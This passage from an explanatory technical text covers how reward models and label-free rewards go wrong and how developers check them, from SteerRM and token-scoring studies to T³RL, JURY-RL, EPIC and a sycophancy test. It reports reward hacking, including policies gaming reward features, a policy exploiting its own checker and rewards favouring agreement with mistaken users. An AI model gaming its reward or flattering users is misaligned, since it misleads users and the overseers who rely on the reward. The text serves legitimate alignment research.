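Sparse autoencoders can also help repair existing reward models, many of which give higher scores to responses with headings, bold text and lists. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of responses. The two responses in each pair had the same words, but one had this formatting and the other was in plain text. They looked for features that were consistently more active in the formatted version, selected the top ten, and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored a response.

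The test was RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect responses in different styles. The table shows results averaged over six reward models based on Llama 3.1.

| Comparisons | Better-formatted response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The correct one | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Normal | Neither | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Hard | The incorrect one | 46.2% | 53.5% |

The models became better at choosing a plain correct response over a well-formatted wrong one, but they lost accuracy on easy comparisons, where formatting had been a helpful clue. Subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations, without an autoencoder, did far more damage, lowering overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%.

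Sun and colleagues state that the method eliminates differences based on formatting, but their results suggest a smaller effect. If style had no influence, accuracy would be about the same on the easy and hard comparisons. The gap fell from 42 points to 29.5, so about 70% of it remained. Some of that may come from other aspects of style, such as length.

The search may also have missed some formatting features. It used autoencoders trained on the original Llama model, which reconstructed the reward models' activations well only in the first ten of 32 layers. The search did not go beyond layer 9, and most of the formatting features it found were in layers 1 to 3. Even in the layers it covered, replacing the activations with their reconstructions changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 on average before the researchers removed any feature.

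A feature can also affect one reward model much more than another. Sun and colleagues removed the ten features they had found in one model from a second model, called Tulu. Tulu's accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but its accuracy on easy ones fell from 91.9% to 54.2%, and its overall accuracy fell by 6.5 points. Removing Tulu's own ten features had produced smaller changes and a slight overall improvement.

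### Scoring every one-word answer

Another approach searches a reward model's outputs instead of examining its internals. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma 2.

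Two reward models from the same developer gave very different results. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The one based on Llama scored "freedom" highest, and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code, but also to "homosexuals".

Some answers, such as "depends", scored well as both the greatest and the worst thing ever, so the two rankings were not simply the reverse of each other. More common words also tended to score higher. When the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word is, this effect remained significant in eight of the ten models for the worst thing and in five for the greatest. They suggest that the original language model's word probabilities carry over into the reward.

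Christian and colleagues compared the models with people using data from a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The data included 1.8 million comparisons of about 7,500 items. On average, a reward model and the website's users put about 65% of pairs in the same order, while two reward models agreed on about 78%. People ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the models was 320. "Black people" was around 203rd for people and 6,591st for the models. The researchers think the models probably ranked it so low because the names of such groups appear so often in the rejected responses used to train models to be harmless.

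The website's visitors are probably not representative, and they saw pictures that the models did not. The low rank of an identity group is still a serious warning that average benchmark accuracy would not have revealed.

The search is conclusive for one-word answers because it covers all of them. Testing every two-token answer would require about 16 billion scores with the Llama vocabulary. For longer answers, the researchers used an optimisation method that finds high-scoring text without trying every possible answer, and they saw similar patterns.

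### Values that come from pretraining

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, and the contrast between "love" and "freedom" came from that language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the same ten reward models with 54 versions of the question. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with *agency*, such as "success" and "skills", and with *communion*, such as "friends" and "relationships".

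For questions about good things, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about bad things. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama models. The bias is a matter of degree, since communion words outnumbered agency words in both groups.

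The original Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way before preference training. To measure the difference, the researchers treated it as a reward. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it probability q, then log(q/p) is, up to scale, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. This is close to a label-free reward, since it is computed entirely from the two models' probabilities.

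The raw ratio gives too much importance to tokens that neither model would produce, so they multiplied it by the average probability:

score = ½ · (p + q) · log(q / p)

A token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9 but a score near zero, while one that rises from 0.2 to 0.5 has a log ratio of 0.9 and a score of 0.32. For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model.

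The researchers trained one reward model from Llama and one from Gemma on the same 77,000 preferences with identical settings. The gap between them narrowed early in training but never closed. With a different dataset, roughly 100,000 preferences closed most of the gap, but reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many preferences.

This is a particular concern for reward models trained on coherent labels. Human preferences bring in outside evidence that can counteract a pretrained bias. When the pretrained model also produces the labels, the same bias can affect both the labels and the network that learns from them. Wen and colleagues' assistant used 5,000 comparisons, far fewer than Christian and colleagues needed, although the models and tasks were too different to compare directly.

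### Does a named feature show what training will pursue?

A feature's name describes the texts that activated it when researchers examined the reward model. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to produce high-scoring responses, some of which may activate the feature without having the quality it is named for. If a feature named "ethical considerations" also activates on polite closing remarks, the policy could get a higher reward by adding such remarks to every response.

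To predict the effect of training, we need to know what the policy already tends to write as well as how much weight the reward model gives each feature. Suppose careful calculation adds 2 to the reward and appears in 1% of a model's responses, while a polite closing adds 1 and appears in half of them, independently. Under the optimal policy with β = 1, the share with careful calculation rises from 1% to about 7%, and the share with a polite closing rises from 50% to 73%. Polite closings gain more percentage points, although careful calculation has twice the weight.

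An exhaustive search comes closer to showing what optimisation would push a policy towards, because it finds the highest-scoring responses. But a policy that stays near its starting point may never produce them. For example, one of the Gemma model's highest-scoring answers was "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. A trained assistant is unlikely to use the word if the original model almost never did.

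Named features are therefore most useful as hypotheses to test. If a feature for formatting has a large effect on the score, a developer can write pairs of responses that differ only in formatting, as Sun and colleagues did, and then train a policy to see whether its responses become more heavily formatted. The main results for SARM and SteerRM so far concern the scores and accuracy of reward models, not the behaviour of policies trained with them.

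Large laboratories have also moved towards narrower questions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand fully how neural networks work, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has favoured research likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models may now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another is the need to investigate why models have behaved badly in real incidents.

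Cammarata is more optimistic about understanding whole networks. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most individual neurons are understandable, and that sparse autoencoders lead researchers to study an approximate model instead of the real one. SteerRM's reconstruction errors illustrate this problem. If Cammarata is right, researchers could interpret a reward model's neurons directly, but they would still have to test what a policy does to activate them.

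## How can a label-free reward be checked against the intended goal?

A suspicious feature inside a reward model suggests that the model may be rewarding the wrong thing, but testing this requires some information about the intended goal. A set of correct answers, an outside program, a trusted reward function and a well-chosen test case each provide some of that information, while a vote count provides none. Each of these four checks can miss different errors.

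### Signals from the model alone

The easiest checks use numbers that a training run already produces, such as the share of responses that agree, the entropy of the predictions, the KL divergence from the starting model and the reward itself. These can expose some failures even when the developer doesn't know any correct answers. For example, the developer can stop the run if the model starts giving the same answer to unrelated questions or its responses fill with repetition.

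Good training metrics are weak evidence that a label-free reward matches the intended goal. In the runs by He and colleagues, agreement rose both when training on 32 problems, where accuracy held up, and when training on the full DAPO set, where accuracy collapsed.

A model that answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time produces the same responses whether "yes" is right or wrong, so better statistics on those responses would not show whether the answer is correct. As Wang and colleagues point out, a large majority for a wrong answer can therefore look highly reliable.

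### A few correct answers

A developer who has correct answers to some questions can keep those answers out of training and use them for *early stopping*. This means measuring the model's accuracy on those questions at regular intervals and keeping the most accurate checkpoint. It works well for majority-vote and confidence rewards, because training on them often raises accuracy at first and then lowers it.

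The size of the set determines what it can detect. If a model answers a share p of questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy on n randomly chosen questions is

√(p · (1 − p) / n)

With 200 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. A test of this size would clearly show a fall from 60% to 40%, but it could not reliably detect a fall of two points. When the developer picks the best of many checkpoints, its score is also partly due to luck, so a second labelled set is needed to measure its accuracy.

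Developers can also use labelled questions to check calibration. They group the questions by the winning answer's share of the votes and measure how often that answer is correct in each group. If answers with at least 80% of the votes are nearly always correct, training can use only those.

Both uses assume that the labelled questions resemble the real task, but the labelled questions will often be easier, because people can answer easy questions more cheaply and reliably. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that, after majority-vote training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 95.0% on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 47.0% on the hardest. A developer with answers only to the easiest questions would have overestimated performance on the hardest by 48 points.

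Calibration measured on easy questions may not hold on hard ones, because a unanimous vote that reflects a correct answer on an easy question may reflect a repeated mistake on a hard one. If a check of 100 questions drawn at random from the real task finds no errors, the error rate on that task is probably below 3%, but the same result on 100 easier questions wouldn't support that estimate.

### How long until a model collapses?

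He et al. measure how soon a model collapses. They train it with the majority-vote reward and record the *Model Collapse Step*, the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of rewards that match those an answer key would give. Once all responses to a question agree, it is 100% for that question if they are right and 0% if they are wrong. A value below 1% therefore means the model has settled on wrong answers to almost every question.

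The researchers also trained seven Qwen, Llama and OLMo models on the true answers to the DAPO problems and measured the gain on AIME 2024. Models that took longer to collapse under majority voting gained more from the true answers. The step at which a model collapsed predicted this gain better than a common alternative, the difference between a model's accuracy in one attempt and its chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. Random guessing can inflate that difference on multiple-choice questions.

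The test also takes fairly little compute. Updating each model after every question made collapse happen sooner and left the ranking of the models roughly the same. With this setting, the seven runs took 662 steps in total. He et al. put the runs' token use at 1.19 billion, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models on the true answers.

Three of the models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195. The correlation may therefore largely reflect a difference between these two groups, but seven models are too few to tell whether it does. The method also requires the developer to have true answers, even though they aren't used in training. He and colleagues list it as requiring none, but their formula for reward accuracy compares each reward with the one a true answer would produce.

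The Model Collapse Step measures the starting model, in particular how often its confident answers to these problems are correct. It can help a developer choose which model to train, but not find which pseudo-labels are wrong. It also depends only on the final answers, so it would be the same whether the designers wanted correct final answers or explanations that a student could follow.

### Giving verified answers more votes

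An outside program can provide evidence about whether an individual answer is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds this kind of check to majority voting in a method called T³RL. A second language model reads each response and writes a short Python program that recomputes the answer, preferably from the question alone. An interpreter runs the program. If the output matches the response's answer, that response gets ω votes instead of one. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label.

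In the earlier example of eight responses, four answered 12, two answered 15, one answered 9 and one answered 7. If 15 is correct, ω = 5, and the program verifies only the two 15s, then 15 gets ten votes and 12 gets four, so the false majority loses and the two correct responses earn the reward. If the program also wrongly verified one of the 12s, 15 would still win by ten votes to eight. If it wrongly verified two, 12 would win by twelve votes to ten.

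On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 20.8% with T³RL and 15.8% with plain voting. The difference is only one and a half problems out of 30, but T³RL did better in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark in the paper. The gain was much larger on logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, where the logic solver Z3 replaced Python. Plain voting lowered accuracy on these puzzles from 52.1% to 48.6%, while T³RL raised it to 78.5%.

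The verifying model can be poor at solving the problems itself. The one used for the AIME result solves 1.7% of AIME problems on its own. When the policy verified its own responses instead, accuracy was 16.7%, so a separate verifier helped.

The verifier was still only roughly 73% accurate, and even that figure is hard to interpret, because a verifier that rejected every response from a weak model would score at least as well. Its errors explain why giving verified responses extra votes worked better than discarding all unverified ones, which also throws away correct answers that the program failed to confirm.

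A poor enough verifier lowers accuracy. With a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier, T³RL gave a small Qwen model an average accuracy of 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for plain voting. The verifier often copied the answer from the response into a program that only printed it. The program's output therefore matched the answer, and the response counted as verified even though nothing had been checked.

### Requiring a proof

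Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, reward the majority answer only if a program can prove it. For each question, their system takes three steps:

1. A language model translates the question and the majority answer into a formal statement in Lean, making up to eight attempts.
2. A second model selects a translation that matches the original question.
3. A third model makes up to 16 attempts to write a proof, which Lean checks.

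One question asks for the largest value of xy(72 − 3x − 4y) when x and y are positive and 3x + 4y is less than 72. The proposed answer was 1152. The Lean proof shows that x = 8 and y = 6 give this value and that no other allowed pair gives more. A large language model judging the same answer without Lean went wrong by assuming that x and y are equal.

If Lean accepts a proof, responses with the majority answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. If it does not, the majority answer may be wrong, or the system may have failed to translate or prove a correct one. Giving every response 0 would teach the model nothing, so Chen and colleagues use a fallback reward. Let α be the majority's share of the responses. For a response outside the majority, let z be the share of the *other* non-majority responses that give the same answer, and let z̄ be the average of z over the non-majority responses.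 The rewards are

majority: −cα + cα²

others: α · (z − z̄) + cα²

where c is 0.01 in the main experiments. In the example, α is 0.5, z is 1/3 for each 15 and 0 for the 9 and the 7, and z̄ is 1/6. This gives −0.0025 to each 12, about 0.086 to each 15, and about −0.081 to the 9 and the 7. The table shows the advantages that GRPO would compute from the rewards in each method.

| Final answer | Responses | Plain majority vote | T³RL, both 15s verified | JURY-RL, no proof of 12 |
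|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | +1.00 | −0.58 | −0.04 |
| 15 | 2 | −1.00 | +1.73 | +1.46 |
| 9 | 1 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.37 |
| 7 | 1 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.37 |

Both methods block the false majority, but the fallback favours 15 only because it is the second most common answer. If 9 were correct, the fallback would push the model away from it. If 12 were correct and the system had failed to find a proof, training would favour a wrong answer. A failed translation can therefore reward a mistake, although Chen and colleagues describe such failures as conservative errors.

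When measured on the training questions, 84.5% of the answers the proof system accepted were correct, and it accepted 88.0% of the correct answers. For the language-model judge, the figures were 75.9% and 96.1%. Suppose that 60 of 100 majority answers are correct. At these rates, the proof system would accept about 53 of the correct answers and 10 of the 40 wrong ones, while the judge would accept about 58 correct and 18 wrong. The proof system would therefore block most of the wrong majority answers, but not all.

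The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Model | True answers | Majority vote | JURY-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 35.6% | 32.6% | 35.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.5% | 30.9% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 41.4% | 43.9% |

JURY-RL nearly matched or slightly beat training on true answers, but an inconsistency in the paper makes small differences between methods hard to trust. For Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics, the individual benchmark results average 48.4% with true answers and 46.9% with JURY-RL, but the paper's summary reverses the order, giving 46.6% with true answers and 48.1% with JURY-RL.

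One variant rewards the majority answer even when the system finds no proof. By the paper's formulas, this is the same as plain majority voting, since the majority answer gets a reward of 1 either way. Yet Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.2% with the variant and 41.4% with plain voting. Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to reinforcing unproved answers, but plain voting reinforces them too. The gap may come from variation between runs or from an unreported difference in the setup.

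### When the model checks its own work

He and colleagues tested a checker that needs no outside program during training. The task was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 2, 3 and 6. A solution like (2 + 6) · 3 takes some search to find but only one line of arithmetic to check. The model wrote solutions, then judged each one correct or incorrect in response to a separate prompt, and this judgement was the reward.

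He et al. trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. For both models, self-verification led to higher accuracy than a reward for confidence. The share of rewards that matched the true ones fell at around step 200, which the researchers interpret as the policy trying to exploit its own checker. The share then recovered and stayed above 50%. This is weak evidence on its own, since a coin toss would also match about half the time. The policy's true success rate also kept rising, which is better evidence.

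The results depended heavily on the starting model and the wording of the prompt. A version of Qwen3-1.7B that already followed instructions started above 60% and rose to over 80% with either of two verification prompts. The base version learned with only one of them. A developer would need true scores to find out which prompt worked, and Countdown's exact scoring program can provide them.

He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward because checking an answer is much easier than solving the problem. But the policy's own weights produce the solution and the check, so a mistaken belief can affect both. The result is encouraging for tasks where the model can check answers reliably, but it is weak evidence about other tasks.

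### Goals that nobody has written down

A checker tests a written specification, which may not match the intended problem. Chen and colleagues trace most of their system's wrong acceptances to translation into Lean. Harder problems are also harder to translate. Their system produced a valid Lean statement for 97.1% of the problems in one standard collection but for only 66.7% of those in AIME 2025, and even a valid statement can have the wrong meaning.

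Many goals have no specification to translate. Yang and colleagues cite creative writing, open-ended questions and complex interactions with an environment. In these tasks, several outcomes may be acceptable, and their quality can depend on context or on consequences that appear much later. For example, a Python program can check the total in a refund letter, but not whether the letter will satisfy the customer.

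### Distance from a reference reward

Another way to check a learned reward function is to compare it with a reward function that people already trust. Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading, because potential shaping and changes of scale alter them without changing which policies are best. A distance called EPIC, which Adam Gleave and others proposed, removes both. It first replaces each reward with

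C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ · R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ · R(S, A, S′)]

where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions, with S and S′ drawn from the same one. If someone adds a potential to R, the extra terms cancel, so C stays the same. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions, which ignores their scale, and converts it into a distance:

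distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

When a whole response gets one score, the equivalent of the first step is to subtract the prompt's average score from each response's score. For example, if the trusted reward gives three responses to one prompt scores of 2, 1 and 0, subtracting their average of 1 leaves 1, 0 and -1.

| Learned scores | Correlation with trusted scores | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20 | 1 | 0 |
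| 40, 20, 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20, 30, 40 | −1 | 1 |

The first set of scores is equivalent to the trusted one, even though it looks nothing like it. The last set contains the same numbers as the first but has the opposite meaning.

STARC, a newer family of distances between reward functions, also accounts for how the environment responds to actions. Skalse and Abate reported STARC distances. Their two reward functions for the slippery grid have a distance of 0 in that grid and 1 once it is no longer slippery. A small distance in one environment therefore supports using a reward there, but may be uninformative about using it in another.

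EPIC's main limitation, as Michaud and colleagues point out, is that it needs a reference reward, and people use reward learning when they can't write one down. STARC has the same limitation. The distances are still useful for testing a learning method on tasks with known rewards. A developer can also compare two learned rewards. If the distance between them is large, at least one is wrong, but two rewards that share a mistake can also be close together.

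### Situations where the proxy and the goal separate

Without a reference reward, people can still judge particular cases. The most useful cases are those in which the proxy and the intended goal favour different behaviour, and an unfamiliar situation doesn't guarantee this. Michaud and colleagues' faulty maze reward still produced good policies when they added a second goal to the maze. An object that removes goals, which they only imagined, would have exposed the error.

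Tests of whether a label-free reward matches the intended goal should examine both the reward and a policy trained on it, because a policy's capability and the fidelity of its feedback are separate things to evaluate, as Yang and colleagues stress.

Suppose a team has trained a reward model on coherent labels that should reflect helpfulness, and worries that it scores agreement with the user instead. The team could test this as follows:

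1. Write 400 prompts in which a user states a belief that people can check. In half of them the belief is correct, and in the other half it is mistaken.
2. Write an accurate and an inaccurate response to each prompt, one agreeing with the user and one disagreeing. Match the two for length, tone and formatting.
3. Record how often the reward model prefers the accurate response, separately for each half.
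4. Train a policy on the reward. As a control, train a copy of the same starting model with random rewards and the same number of updates.
5. Give both policies new prompts from mistaken users, and have people who don't know which policy wrote which response judge how often each one corrects the mistake.

Accuracy and agreement coincide in the first half of the prompts and conflict in the second, so the two results from step 3 together distinguish between several explanations.

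| Prefers accuracy when the user is correct | Prefers accuracy when the user is mistaken | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Usually | Usually | Agreement does not explain the scores on these prompts |
| Usually | Rarely | The reward follows agreement when the two conflict |
| Rarely | Rarely | The labels are probably reversed |
| Rarely | Usually | The reward favours contradicting the user |
| About half the time | About half the time | The scores depend mostly on something else |

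The second row shows the silent failure from the earlier example, in which a reward for agreement was right in 80 of 100 ordinary comparisons. The first row rules out only one explanation. Testing for a preference for long responses would require a separate set of pairs in which the longer response is sometimes worse.

If the trained policy corrects mistaken users less often than the control does, the reward encourages agreement in practice, even if the reward model passed step 3. The policy may have found high-scoring responses unlike any in the written pairs, and the team should read those first. If the trained policy corrects users at least as often as the control, the team has found no sign of the problem at this amount of training. But if it doesn't also earn a clearly higher reward than the control, training has barely optimised the reward, and this second result reveals little about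 it.

If the team trains the policy for much longer, it should repeat the last two steps, because the policy may start writing flattering responses that it almost never produced before.
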